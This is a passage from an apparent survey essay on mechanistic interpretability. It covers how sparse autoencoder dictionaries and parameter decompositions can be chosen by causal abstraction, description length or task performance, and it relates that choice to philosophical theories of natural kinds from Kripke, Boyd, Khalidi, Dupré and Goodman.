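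If every input produces a different activation, a sufficiently complicated transformation can identify the input from the activation. It can then arrange the new coordinates so that each swap produces an activation that the network turns into the output the algorithm requires. In effect, the transformation carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to preserve the input and turn the final activation into an answer.

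Sutter and colleagues then showed that such transformations can be learned in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Their candidate algorithm had one intermediate variable, which represented the repeated name. Only the larger Pythia models they tested, with 160 and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. Yet with a flexible non-linear transformation, the algorithm fitted randomly weighted models of every size with 100% accuracy. With rotations, the fit was nearly perfect only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model.

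Interchange accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that the transformation had not been trained on. Sutter and colleagues therefore want researchers to test whether a mapping generalises. Not every algorithm fitted in practice. In the task with four items, an algorithm that copied the first item reached only about 50% with every type of transformation, which they attribute to the limited capacity of the transformations they trained.

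Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler transformations became sufficient as training went on. The most flexible ones fitted almost perfectly throughout training, while the accuracy of rotations followed the network's performance more closely. They say that this inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but that they can't justify the intuition formally. Rotations were sometimes more accurate on the task than the network itself, so even they may have learned part of the task. That leaves no principled way to decide how much accuracy would justify a more complex transformation.

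The case for linear mappings is partly empirical. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks that store sequences in clearly non-linear form, but reports no known example of a pretrained large language model with a non-linear representation of a causal variable. The circular representation of weekdays counts as linear here because a linear map can pick out the plane it lies in. In a similar dispute about matching brain activity to computational models, some neuroscientists consider linear mappings too permissive and others too restrictive.

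### Walls and rocks

Philosophers encountered a similar problem long before interpretability research. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a fixed number of states. For example, suppose an automaton goes through states A, B, A, B, and a rock is in slightly different physical states r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄ at four successive moments. If A is defined as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock also goes through A, B, A, B.

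John Searle wrote in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that the wall behind him contained some pattern of molecular movements with the same structure as the word processor WordStar. He concluded that computation is observer-relative, meaning that a physical system computes something only because someone interprets it as computing it. If that is true of neural networks, an inventory of the variables they compute with depends at least partly on the observer's interpretation.

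David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that implementation also depends on what a system would do in other circumstances. Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock did during those four moments. A word processor must respond correctly to any key a user might press, and nothing in the wall's behaviour guarantees that. He added that a computation's state usually has several parts, each of which needs its own physical component, and that these components must affect each other as the computation requires. A wall has no parts that interact like the parts of WordStar. Searle had accepted that a stricter definition might exclude the wall but thought that computation would still depend on an observer.

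Sutter and colleagues prove that the appeal to other circumstances is not enough on its own. Their mappings cover every possible input and every swap of values those inputs can produce, and each variable has its own group of coordinates. The algorithms fit anyway because the transformation defines the coordinates after someone has chosen the algorithm. Chalmers's reply therefore needs components that researchers can identify independently of the algorithm they are testing. Neurons would qualify, but many features do not have their own neuron. Directions would also qualify if there is independent evidence that the network stores and reads information linearly.

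The failure on new names is close to Chalmers's original objection, since a mapping built from a limited set of cases may not describe other cases. The many explanations for the XOR network raise a different issue, because Chalmers accepted that one system can implement several computations, though he denied that a rock implements every computation. It can be a fact about the network that both algorithms pass, even if an observer still has to choose which one to report.

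### Three accounts of modular addition

Researchers have examined one small computation closely enough to compare successive explanations of it. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer, a tiny network of the same general type as today's language models. It had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so 100 and 20 give 7.

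They found that the network represents each number as a position on several circles. For a circle with frequency w, the position of a is given by cos(wa) and sin(wa). Their account is that the network multiplies these values to find the position of the sum, using the identity

cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

and a similar one for the sine. It then picks the answer whose position agrees best across the circles. The account did not explain how a block of ReLU neurons could multiply. The researchers checked all 12,769 pairs of numbers and found that multiplication described the result well.

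A later hypothesis filled this gap with another identity, xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. Several ReLU neurons together can approximate the squaring function with straight line segments, so a network can use this identity to approximate multiplication.

*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024) gave a third account, for closely related networks that give equal weight to the two numbers before passing them to the neurons. Adding the two positions on a circle gives a point at the angle u = w(a + b)/2, half the angle the network needs. Each neuron has a preferred angle φ, and its output is proportional to ReLU(cos(u − φ)). The next layer multiplies this output by a weight proportional to cos(2φ) and adds up the results. With many neurons whose preferred angles are spread around the circle, the sum approximates an integral:

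∫ ReLU(cos(u − φ))·cos(2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2u)

Since 2u = w(a + b), this is the required position, apart from a constant. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under a curve. Just 16 evenly spaced neurons are fairly accurate, giving 0.693 for u = 0, compared with an exact value of 0.667.

The third account contradicts the second about what an individual neuron does, since one describes a segment of a parabola and the other a rectangle under a trigonometric curve. The third account also makes a different prediction from exact multiplication. Adding the two positions gives a point whose distance from the centre depends on a − b, so the signal for the sum varies with |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. On the circle that goes round once in 113 steps, the pairs (29, 29) and (57, 1) have the same sum, but the second pair's signal would be about 1.4% as strong as the first's. With exact multiplication,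 the two signals would be equally strong. The network can still find the right answer because it uses other circles.

Measurements can confirm that the third account corrects the earlier ones for the networks it describes. The original network may have worked differently, since Zhong and colleagues had shown in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that small changes in a network's design can lead it to learn a different algorithm for modular addition. All three accounts agree that the network represents the numbers and their sum as positions on circles, so the corrections would change an inventory that described each neuron's contribution but not one that listed only those positions.

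## Choosing a dictionary by description length or by task

More than one dictionary can pass the tests described so far, so a researcher who wants a single inventory needs another rule for choosing among them. Some researchers have proposed choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the data, or the one that works best on a given task. Others look for the inventory in the network's weights instead of its activations.

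### Dictionaries as codes

The minimum description length principle (MDL) treats an explanation as a way of compressing data and prefers the one that needs the fewest bits. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied it to SAEs. Suppose someone wants to send a network's activations to a friend, who will accept a certain amount of error. The sender transmits the dictionary once and then a sparse code for each activation, and the friend uses the dictionary to rebuild the activations. If the dictionary has D latents, L of them are active and each strength takes B bits, the code for one activation needs at most about

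L × (B + log₂ D)

bits, because picking one latent out of D takes log₂ D bits.

For an SAE on GPT-2 Small with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per strength, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 entries of the activation at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits. A third option is a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one is ever active. A sparsity penalty alone would favour this dictionary, but the formula gives about 2,006 bits for it. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently because it multiplies by the 7 bits instead of adding them.) The comparison slightly favours the SAE, because the other two reproduce the activations exactly and the SAE doesn't.

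Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained SAEs of different sizes, all with the same reconstruction error, on images of handwritten digits. Small dictionaries had latents for fragments of digits, and very large ones had latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset. A medium-sized dictionary gave the shortest description, and its latents were strokes that several digits share.

A short description can still be unreadable, like a compressed computer file. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, that people can understand each latent separately and explain several active latents by combining their explanations. They let the user decide how much reconstruction error is acceptable, then store each latent's strength as coarsely as that error allows.

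### Colours and shapes in bits

The earlier example of three colours and three shapes shows how much description length depends on the code. Every active latent in a given dictionary has the same strength in this example, so we can ignore strengths and count only the bits needed to name the active latents. With six latents, two are active on each input, and naming one of the 15 possible pairs takes log₂ 15 = 3.91 bits. With nine latents, one for each combination, naming the active one takes log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits.

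The larger dictionary saves 0.74 bits per input, but the sender has to transmit three more directions. Each direction is 768 numbers of 16 bits, so the three take up 36,864 bits. The total saving exceeds this after about 50,000 inputs. A researcher with 10,000 inputs should therefore list six concepts and one with a million inputs should list nine, even if they are studying the same network.

Some of the 15 pairs never occur, because nothing in the example has two colours. A code designed for inputs with exactly one colour and one shape needs log₂ 3 bits for each, or 3.17 in total. With this code, both dictionaries need the same number of bits per input, so the smaller one gives the shorter total description at every data size. The table also includes two codes from Ayonrinde and colleagues. One is their formula without the strengths. The other encodes whether each latent is active, using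 a number of bits that depends on how often that latent is active.

| What the code sends | Bits per input, six latents | Bits per input, nine latents | Inputs after which nine wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| The active set as a whole | 3.91 | 3.17 | 50,000 |
| Each active latent separately | 5.17 | 3.17 | 18,400 |
| Active or not, for every latent | 5.51 | 4.53 | 37,600 |
| One colour and one shape | 3.17 | 3.17 | never |

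A code that exploited every regularity in the data would need the same number of bits to encode the data with either dictionary, because each combined latent translates into exactly one pair and back. Only the length of the dictionaries themselves would then differ, and even that is disputable. The nine directions are scaled sums of pairs of the six, so the sender could transmit the six and a short instruction for computing the nine. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes three measures of simplicity that may rank explanations differently: the number of things an explanation posits, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. Counting entries favours the six latents, while the shortest program would be almost equally long for either dictionary.

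For a language model, the dictionary adds little to the total description length. Storing 25,000 directions for GPT-2 Small takes about 307 million bits. At 1,405 bits per token, the codes exceed that after some 220,000 tokens, and researchers train SAEs on hundreds of millions or billions of tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore leave the dictionary out of the total, so in practice only the bits needed to specify which latents are active limit splitting.

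Minimising description length can discourage some combined latents. Suppose two features are each present on 10% of inputs, independently of each other. Reporting them separately takes 0.938 bits per input, and adding a third latent for the combination raises this to 0.954. If the features occur together on 8% of inputs, the third latent reduces the total to 0.685. Sparsity favours the combined latent in both cases, but description length favours it only when the features are strongly correlated. The same code is shorter with nine latents for colours and shapes, even though colour and shape are independent, because it doesn't account for one colour excluding the others.

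Choosing a different code can also favour general concepts. Suppose 20% of inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. An ordinary SAE might have one latent for birds and another for all other animals, and encoding the two separately takes 0.938 bits per input. A code that reports "animal" first, and "bird" only if there is an animal, needs 0.922 bits. This code therefore favours an "animal" latent that is also active on birds, which absorption would prevent.

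### Later codes

More recent work has changed what the description includes. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) counts active latents and leaves out the dictionary, so a dictionary of nine latents beats one of six from the first input. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) counts the total strength of the codes plus each latent's greatest strength anywhere in the data. If the two terms had equal weight, nine latents would beat six after about a dozen inputs instead of 50,000.

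Fel and colleagues use description length to compare ordinary SAEs with their block-sparse featurizers, which select groups of directions instead of single ones. Their code has four parts: which blocks are active, the values inside those blocks, the remaining error, and the dictionary. Identifying the active blocks takes the most bits, and grouping directions greatly reduces that number. For example, picking 12 out of 3,000 latents takes about 110 bits, but picking 4 out of 1,000 blocks of three takes about 35. On a vision model, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest description, and the best block size fell as the dictionary grew. Description length can thus help researchers choose how many dimensions each unit has, as well as how many units to use, once they have fixed the code and the acceptable error.

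### Mechanisms in the weights

All these codes describe activations, but a network's computation is in its weights. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into parts and lists those parts as the network's mechanisms. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent takes the dot product of its input with the direction v and adds that multiple of u to the output. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

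Many sums produce the same matrix, so the method needs further conditions. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) requires the parts to be faithful (they add up to the original weights), few (each input needs as few of them as possible) and simple. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) makes the faithfulness condition stricter. An auxiliary network estimates which parts each token needs, and switching off the others, fully or partly and in any combination, should hardly change the model's predictions. During training, an adversary searches for the combinations that change the predictions most.

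This condition is meant to prevent splitting. Suppose a matrix copies every vector in a plane. Two perpendicular subcomponents can do the copying, but most inputs need both. A decomposition into eight subcomponents, spaced 22.5° apart, could look sparser if only the nearest one were marked as necessary for each input. But if the adversary leaves all eight switched on, the output is four times too large, so this decomposition fails the condition.

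Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, with an average of 205 needed per token. When they increased the number available from about 19,500 to 156,000, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The transcoders they trained for comparison used almost every latent they had, so larger dictionaries produced longer lists. For parameter decomposition, the length of the inventory does not seem to depend on how many entries the researcher allows.

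The decomposition is only partly faithful. Using only the subcomponents marked as needed, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. An adversarial search for damaging ablations changed the predictions moderately after 20 steps and made them unrecognisable after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues think requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because an adversary can exploit tiny effects in nearly inactive parts of the network. They suggest requiring robustness only to ablations researchers might realistically want to perform, which makes the standard depend on the researchers' plans.

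The inventory's entries are much less stable than its length. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions with different seeds and compared each subcomponent with its closest match in another run, the average similarity was 0.52 for the v directions and 0.48 for the u directions. It was 0.28 for whole subcomponents, because the similarity of two subcomponent matrices is the product of the similarities of their directions. Untrained subcomponents scored 0.13, 0.13 and 0.01 on the same three measures. Ordinary transcoders scored 0.81, but transcoders trained to preserve the model's predictions, as parameter decompositions are, scored 0.44.

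These results also weaken a second piece of evidence against splitting, which is that only 2.7% of subcomponents in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57% of latents in a pair of transcoders. Subcomponents from different runs rarely match at all, so few could have had several matches. The constant number of subcomponents in use is better evidence against splitting.

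Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct set of mechanisms, and think there may be many equally good decompositions. They also point out that a short description of the weights used on an input is only a stand-in for a short description of the computation. Nobody has a general measure of how simple a mechanism is, so whoever designs the method still has to decide what "simple" means.

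### Narrower targets and larger models

Decompositions agree more when the target is narrow. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) decomposes only the mechanisms that the same four-layer model uses on two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". In each weight matrix, a catch-all component handled everything else. Two runs with different seeds agreed strongly, especially on the directions that subcomponents read from. When the researchers also decomposed each prompt separately, 69 of the 77 subcomponents from the joint decomposition had a strong match: 18 only with the first prompt's list, 19 only with the second's and 32 with both.

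Subcomponents can also be used to edit a model. In a 12-layer model, exchanging the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents made it complete "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and hardly changed its predictions on other text. This is strong evidence that the model uses those parts of its weights for the completions. However, the subcomponents describe how the network handles prompts that the user has to choose, and they differ from those of a full decomposition.

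Bushnaq and colleagues' method has done poorly on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, trained it on one matrix in each of three models. They then showed a language model four texts on which a subcomponent was active and one on which a different subcomponent was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. The language model was right 37% of the time for GPT-2 Small, 20% for Gemma-2-2B and 22% for Qwen-3-8B, compared with 20% for guessing. These tests covered single matrices, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed a whole network together.

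Cao and colleagues argue that the weights alone do not determine the right decomposition. Their method, ASPD, learns a sparse dictionary for the activations while decomposing the weights, and ties each weight component to one latent. Its components scored 68%, 62% and 57% on the same models. But the researcher still sets the number of latents and how many are active, so ASPD depends on the same choices as SAEs.

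### Different tasks, different winners

Another way to choose between dictionaries is to test them on their intended task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count usefulness on a task as one virtue of an explanation, alongside simplicity and accuracy. Under this test, the best dictionary can change with the task, as in the earlier example of colours and shapes.

Suppose the nine combinations are equally common and a researcher wants to detect blue objects with a single latent. The six-latent dictionary has a "blue" latent that is 100% accurate. The nine-latent dictionary reaches 78% at best, because a latent such as "blue square" misses the other two blue shapes. If the task is to detect blue squares, the scores are reversed. The larger dictionary is also better for making a model ignore blue squares. Removing its "blue square" latent affects no other combination, while removing "blue" and "square" from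 the smaller dictionary also changes four others.

If the researcher can combine several latents, both dictionaries detect both concepts perfectly. A linear classifier trained directly on the activations does too. A high score is therefore evidence for a dictionary only if simpler methods do worse. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, one partly random dictionary came close to the trained one at probing, and another equalled it at editing.

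Empirical results also change with the task. Cao and colleagues compared ASPD with a transcoder whose latents they reinterpreted as weight components. In the editing test, they removed the components that most affected a chosen set of features and measured how far the effect was confined to those features. Removing random components would score 1.

| Method in Cao and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, odd one out | Gemma-2-2B, editing | Qwen-3-8B, odd one out | Qwen-3-8B, editing |
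|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 62% | 1.8 | 57% | 11.1 |
| Transcoder | 29% | 4.0 | 60% | 2.0 |
| Bushnaq and colleagues' method | 20% | 0.4 | 22% | 0.8 |

On Gemma, ASPD's components are far easier to interpret, but the transcoder's look better for editing. That editing advantage disappears if the scores are not divided by the result for random components. On Qwen, the two are about equally interpretable, and ASPD is much better for editing. The features in the editing test came from another SAE, so the test evaluates each method's inventory partly against that SAE's.

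Bushnaq and colleagues tested their method by changing one subcomponent by hand so that the model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face. They compared this edit with LoRA, a simpler, standard method that trains a small correction to a model's weights. With 947 training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the manual edit. With 10 examples, it had fewer side effects on nearby text but more on text in general. They had deliberately picked a task that suited their method, and they conclude that manual edits may be worthwhile when labelled examples are scarce or people need to understand the change.

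### Scoring a dictionary as a whole

A general benchmark would save researchers from testing every dictionary on every task. Zhang and Wang object that existing benchmarks are collections of measures with no account of what a good dictionary is for. They propose that its latents should serve as atomic interpretable units, the basic items in explanations of a model's behaviour, and derive five criteria from this. Each latent should represent one concept, no two latents should represent the same concept, every concept should have a latent, every latent should be used, and only a few should be active at once.

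Most benchmarks average over latents, weighting each equally. Zhang and Wang instead measure each latent's dominance, its average share of the total activation. In dictionaries with thousands of latents, the ten most frequently active ones typically supply 7.8% of the total activation. If those ten are hard to interpret, many explanations will be misleading even though the average score is good.

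Zhang and Wang test whether a latent has one clear meaning by having a language model write an explanation of it. A language model then uses the explanation to rank three texts that activate the latent weakly, moderately and strongly. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, the rankings were right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The gap was small on average but reached five to six percentage points for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant gap, perhaps because they had more active latents. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that the results depend on the texts and language models used.

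Dominant latents also have more near-duplicates, meaning latents whose directions have a similarity above 0.7. In the typical SAE, a latent in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many as the average latent. Some of these near-duplicates respond to different tokens. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". The first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only 7 in common. Their directions had a similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations made "aim" more likely in most of the prompts tested.

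Zhang and Wang call it sharding when one concept is divided among latents that are active in different contexts. A sharded dictionary can appear sparse and fully used but contain fewer distinct directions than its size suggests.

The criteria can reveal such faults only once someone has supplied a list of concepts. The nine-latent dictionary fails if the list contains three colours and three shapes, because each latent mixes two concepts, but it meets all five criteria if the list contains the nine combinations instead. Similarly, the latents for "the" and "whose" count as two separate concepts if the list distinguishes articles from possessives, and as shards of one concept if it doesn't.

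## What philosophers mean by natural kinds

Whether "blue square" is one concept or two depends on the list of concepts a benchmark starts from, and the benchmark can't be used to justify that list. Chemists and biologists have a similar problem when they classify substances and organisms. Philosophers use the term "natural kinds" for the groupings that a correct classification would contain, and their usual examples are gold, water and tigers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) calls a grouping natural if it matches divisions in the world, regardless of what people want or do.

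### Three claims about classification

Discussions of natural kinds often run together three claims that can be true or false separately:

- uniqueness: each subject matter has exactly one correct classification
- answerability: facts that nobody chose make some classifications better than others
- selection: people's interests help to decide which classification to use

Chemists group atoms by their number of protons, so carbon-12 and carbon-14 both count as carbon. Someone who groups atoms by mass instead puts carbon-14 with nitrogen-14. Both groupings are based on facts, since nobody chose how many protons an atom has or how heavy it is. Grouping by protons is better for predicting chemical reactions, while grouping by mass is better for predicting how ions of the same charge and speed will curve in a magnetic field. People can therefore choose a grouping based on what they want to predict,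 but their interests don't make either grouping true.

Someone who believes there is only one correct classification can reply that it contains both groupings. That classification is then a list of overlapping categories, and anyone who uses it still needs a reason to pick one category over another.

### Hidden structure

Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity* (1980), and Hilary Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), revived essentialism, the view that each natural kind has an essence, a property that all and only its members have and that they could not have lacked.

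Kripke's argument begins with how people use the word "gold". They picked gold out by its colour and weight before they knew any chemistry, but those properties do not define it. Fool's gold looks much like gold but isn't gold. And if gold's yellow colour turned out to be an optical illusion, people would conclude that gold is not yellow, rather than that gold does not exist. Kripke concludes that something is gold if it has the same underlying structure as the samples people called "gold", which chemists later found to be the element with atomic number 79. He adds that nothing with a different atomic number could have been gold, even though it took experiments to discover gold's atomic number.

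Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. He argued that XYZ is not water, and that it was not water in 1750 either, when nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. So speakers' beliefs don't settle what "water" refers to. Jadeite and nephrite look and feel so similar that people call both "jade", but jadeite contains sodium and aluminium, while nephrite contains calcium, magnesium and iron. Essentialists count them as two kinds because their structures differ.

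Essentialists can accept that interests matter. Putnam held that two samples are the same liquid if they share their important physical properties. Which properties are important, he thought, depends on our interests, though normally they are the structural ones.

The main objection is that few kinds outside physics and chemistry have such an essence. Even for water, everyday judgements follow structure only loosely. Khalidi (2024), in *Natural Kinds*, describes experiments in which people believed that tea and saliva were almost entirely H₂O but did not count them as water. They did count sewer water, which they thought contained much less H₂O. An essentialist can reply that these results are evidence about the word "water", not the substance. Adults' verdicts about the Twin Earth thought experiments may also reflect a habit of mind more than a fact about liquids, since children tend from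 an early age to assume that members of a kind share a hidden nature.

An essentialist examining a feature dictionary would want each entry to correspond to one internal property that all its instances share and nothing else has. If an entry covered two different internal structures, as "jade" does, they would split it.

### Clusters and mechanisms

Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, drops the demand for an essence but keeps the idea that kinds depend on causes. John Locke had held that nature makes things alike and different, but that sorting them into kinds is "the workmanship of the understanding". Boyd replies that if kinds were only that, nobody could learn anything general about substances. Suppose every sample of a substance so far has dissolved in acid because of its microscopic structure. We can expect the next sample to dissolve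 only if we have reason to think its structure is similar, and membership in an arbitrary category gives us no such reason. Boyd concludes that categories must fit the causal structure of the world if they are to support predictions and explanations.

How closely a category must fit the world depends on its use. Boyd expects the definition of "gene" to contain few conventional elements, because biologists use it to explain and predict, whereas the definition of "fish fork" can be almost entirely conventional. The definition of being legally married in New York State is partly conventional. The law requires consent, which matters for psychological explanations, but it also has rules about who counts as a properly ordained member of the clergy.

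Boyd's best-known proposal is that many kinds are homeostatic property clusters. Each member of such a kind has many of the properties in a group, but not necessarily all of them, and some mechanism makes those properties tend to occur together. Biological species are the standard example. Tigers resemble each other in anatomy, physiology and behaviour, partly because interbreeding spreads genes through the population. A tiger without stripes is still a tiger, since no single property in the cluster is essential. The boundaries of a species are also vague, because a new species develops through populations that are intermediate between it and its parent species. Boyd argues that a sharper definition would be worse because it would hide the variation that evolution depends on.

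Ian Hacking objected that people, not nature, decide which loosely similar things belong together, and that classifying people changes how they behave. Boyd accepts that classification can change the people classified but points out that it does so through ordinary causes. A diagnosis may alter a patient's behaviour, and the altered behaviour is as much a fact as any other.

A more damaging objection comes from Craver, who argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009) that convention plays an unavoidable part in deciding which mechanisms define kinds. For example, a biologist who regards interbreeding as the mechanism behind a species may draw its boundary differently from one who emphasises the demands of a shared environment. Appealing to the mechanism, as Boyd does, cannot settle their dispute, because they disagree about which mechanism counts.

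Later philosophers disagree about how much of the account to keep. Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, drops the mechanism and requires only that the cluster of properties be stable. Magnus (2014), in *NK≠HPC*, argues that homeostatic clusters underlie some natural kinds but do not define natural kinds in general. De Canson, in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, defends the original version for diseases, where a bodily mechanism explains why certain symptoms, responses to treatment and prognoses occur together.

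Boyd's account would require a dictionary entry to predict more than the activations used to find it. Researchers would also have to find the mechanism in the network that makes the predicted properties occur together.

### Nodes in a causal network

In *Cognitive Kinds*, Khalidi (2023) thinks that Boyd's requirements are still too strict. The properties of a kind may belong together because of their function or their relations to other things, with no mechanism holding them in place. They also need not be in equilibrium, since independent causes can produce the same combination repeatedly. Khalidi proposes instead that kinds are nodes in causal networks. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, a kind is a highly connected point or a group of such points.

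Gold fits this description, because its atomic number helps explain its density, colour and conductivity. The category "round and green things" does not fit, because, as Khalidi notes, it includes Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls, which have nothing else in common. Real kinds are contrasted here with arbitrary categories, not with conventional ones, so a category that people invented can still be a real kind. Marriage is a convention, but in many societies married men differ from unmarried men in life expectancy, political views and rates of imprisonment.

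Khalidi also rejects two assumptions that would make an inventory tidier. The first is that kinds sort neatly into levels, each built from the one below. But a study of how lithium stabilises mood has to follow a single causal process from ions and neurotransmitters to a person's behaviour. The second is that kinds are strictly separate from the properties that make them up. Being an electron amounts to having a certain mass, charge and spin, yet physicists still count electrons as a kind. On this view, an entry can be real without being atomic, although Leask and colleagues require canonical units to be atomic.

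People's interests lead them to study some causal structures and ignore others, but in Khalidi's view those interests don't shape the structures, except where human beings are part of the causal process.

The difficulty is that anyone who draws a causal diagram must first choose its variables, and different variables might lead to different nodes. If people notice certain properties only because of the limits of their senses, the kinds built from those properties may not be real divisions. Khalidi replies that a choice of properties gains support when it leads to good explanations and predictions, and that scientists often replace the properties they began with. Khalidi acknowledges that this reasoning is circular, because the properties are justified by the kinds they form and the kinds by their properties. The reply also assumes that causation is one objective relation. If there are several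 causal relations, there may be several foundations for kinds.

If psychologists define intelligence as whatever an IQ test measures, the test cannot fail to measure it, but they learn nothing about anything else from the result. The account similarly suggests that a dictionary latent defined only by the texts that activate it would not qualify as a kind. Researchers would also have to connect it causally to other variables in the network.

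### Many real classifications

In *The Disorder of Things* (1993), John Dupré argues that kinds are real but that there is no uniquely correct way to classify things, a view he calls promiscuous realism. One of his examples is the lily family, which in the botanical classification of the time included onions and garlic. A category that contains both garlic and tulips is of no use to a cook or a florist. But the cook's grouping of onions with garlic is not arbitrary, since sulphur compounds give both plants their strong flavour. The botanist's and the cook's classifications cut across each other, and neither is a failed attempt at the other.

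Within biology, too, researchers can group organisms by descent, by interbreeding or by ecological role, and the groups do not always coincide. Dupré concludes that many sets of similarities are real and that which of them matter depends on the purpose of the inquiry. There may even be more natural kinds than human categories can capture, in which case different communities could each pick out some of them correctly.

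Critics worry that if so many classifications are real, the word "real" no longer excludes anything. A pluralist needs a standard for rejecting categories, and Khalidi suggests that the members of a genuine kind must share enough to support generalisations. The category "women, fire, and dangerous things" fails this test, although a community might use it.

Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, instead identifies natural kinds with categories that would serve both humans and a wide range of agents with other aims and mental abilities. Franklin-Hall calls these categories bottlenecks. They exclude categories that would be useful only to agents with our particular aims and abilities. The distinction between gold and lead, for instance, helps jewellers, engineers and toxicologists, but hardly anyone needs to distinguish fish forks from other forks.

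This account is anti-realist because it makes a category's naturalness depend on its usefulness to agents. Its results are still fairly objective, since no single agent's purposes decide them. The theorem on natural latents has a similar motivation, although it concerns which variables other agents can compute, not which ones they would find useful. Franklin-Hall's proposal is weakest in its choice of agents. Someone has to decide how much their aims and abilities may vary, and a wider range will leave fewer bottlenecks.

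Dupré's view would allow several correct dictionaries for one network, as long as each supports its own generalisations. Franklin-Hall's view would single out the entries that appear in the best dictionaries for many different users and tasks.

### Grue

All these realist accounts tie kinds to successful prediction. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954), Nelson Goodman showed that evidence and logic alone do not determine which categories to use in predictions. He defined something as "grue" if it is examined before some future time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations fit two generalisations. "All emeralds are green" predicts that emeralds first examined after t will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" predicts that they will be blue.

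Whether the definition of a colour word mentions a time depends on which words a person starts with, so Goodman argued that the time in the definition of "grue" is not a reason to reject it. He defined "bleen" in the same way as "grue" with the colours reversed. A person who grew up with these two words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen". Goodman preferred "green" because it is entrenched. People have often used it in predictions that succeeded and have never used "grue", and on his account this record entitles them to go on using "green".

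Entrenchment makes the history of a language part of what separates good categories from bad ones. Hacking's *Natural Kinds* (2007) explains that Goodman saw kinds as relevant to particular purposes and thought little more could be said in general. Facts about nature may still make a kind relevant to a purpose.

Similarity does not solve the problem. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), Goodman considered the proposal that two things are similar if they have many properties in common. Suppose that every set of objects counts as a property. With three objects there are eight sets, and any two of the objects belong together to exactly two of them, the pair and the whole trio. With n objects, the number of shared properties is

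2ⁿ⁻²

for every pair. A labrador then has no more in common with a greyhound than with a teapot. To get a different answer, someone has to decide which properties count. Elhage and colleagues met the same difficulty when they rejected "any function of the input" as a definition of a feature.

W. V. Quine, in *Natural Kinds* (1969), looked for the answer in biology and the history of science. People are born with a sense of similarity, and natural selection has probably adjusted it to regularities that helped their ancestors survive. Scientists later revise it. For example, a marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but biologists place it closer to the kangaroo. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine describes a gradual move from the "immediate, subjective, animal sense of similarity" to one based on scientific hypotheses.

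Neural networks bear on Quine's idea. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that if networks developed the same concepts as people, this would suggest that human concepts come from solving hard prediction problems rather than from an inborn ability to find natural kinds. Freiesleben interprets the evidence to mean that networks probably learn some human concepts and some that no human uses.

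Realists usually reply to Goodman that if kinds don't correspond to anything in the world, it is unclear why some categories work so much better than others. The entrenchment of "green" reflects its past success but doesn't explain it.

The grue problem also applies to the labels researchers give to latents in a feature dictionary. The texts a researcher uses to choose a label will fit many other labels equally well, so the researcher has to test the label on new inputs for which the other labels predict something different.

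### Degrees of naturalness

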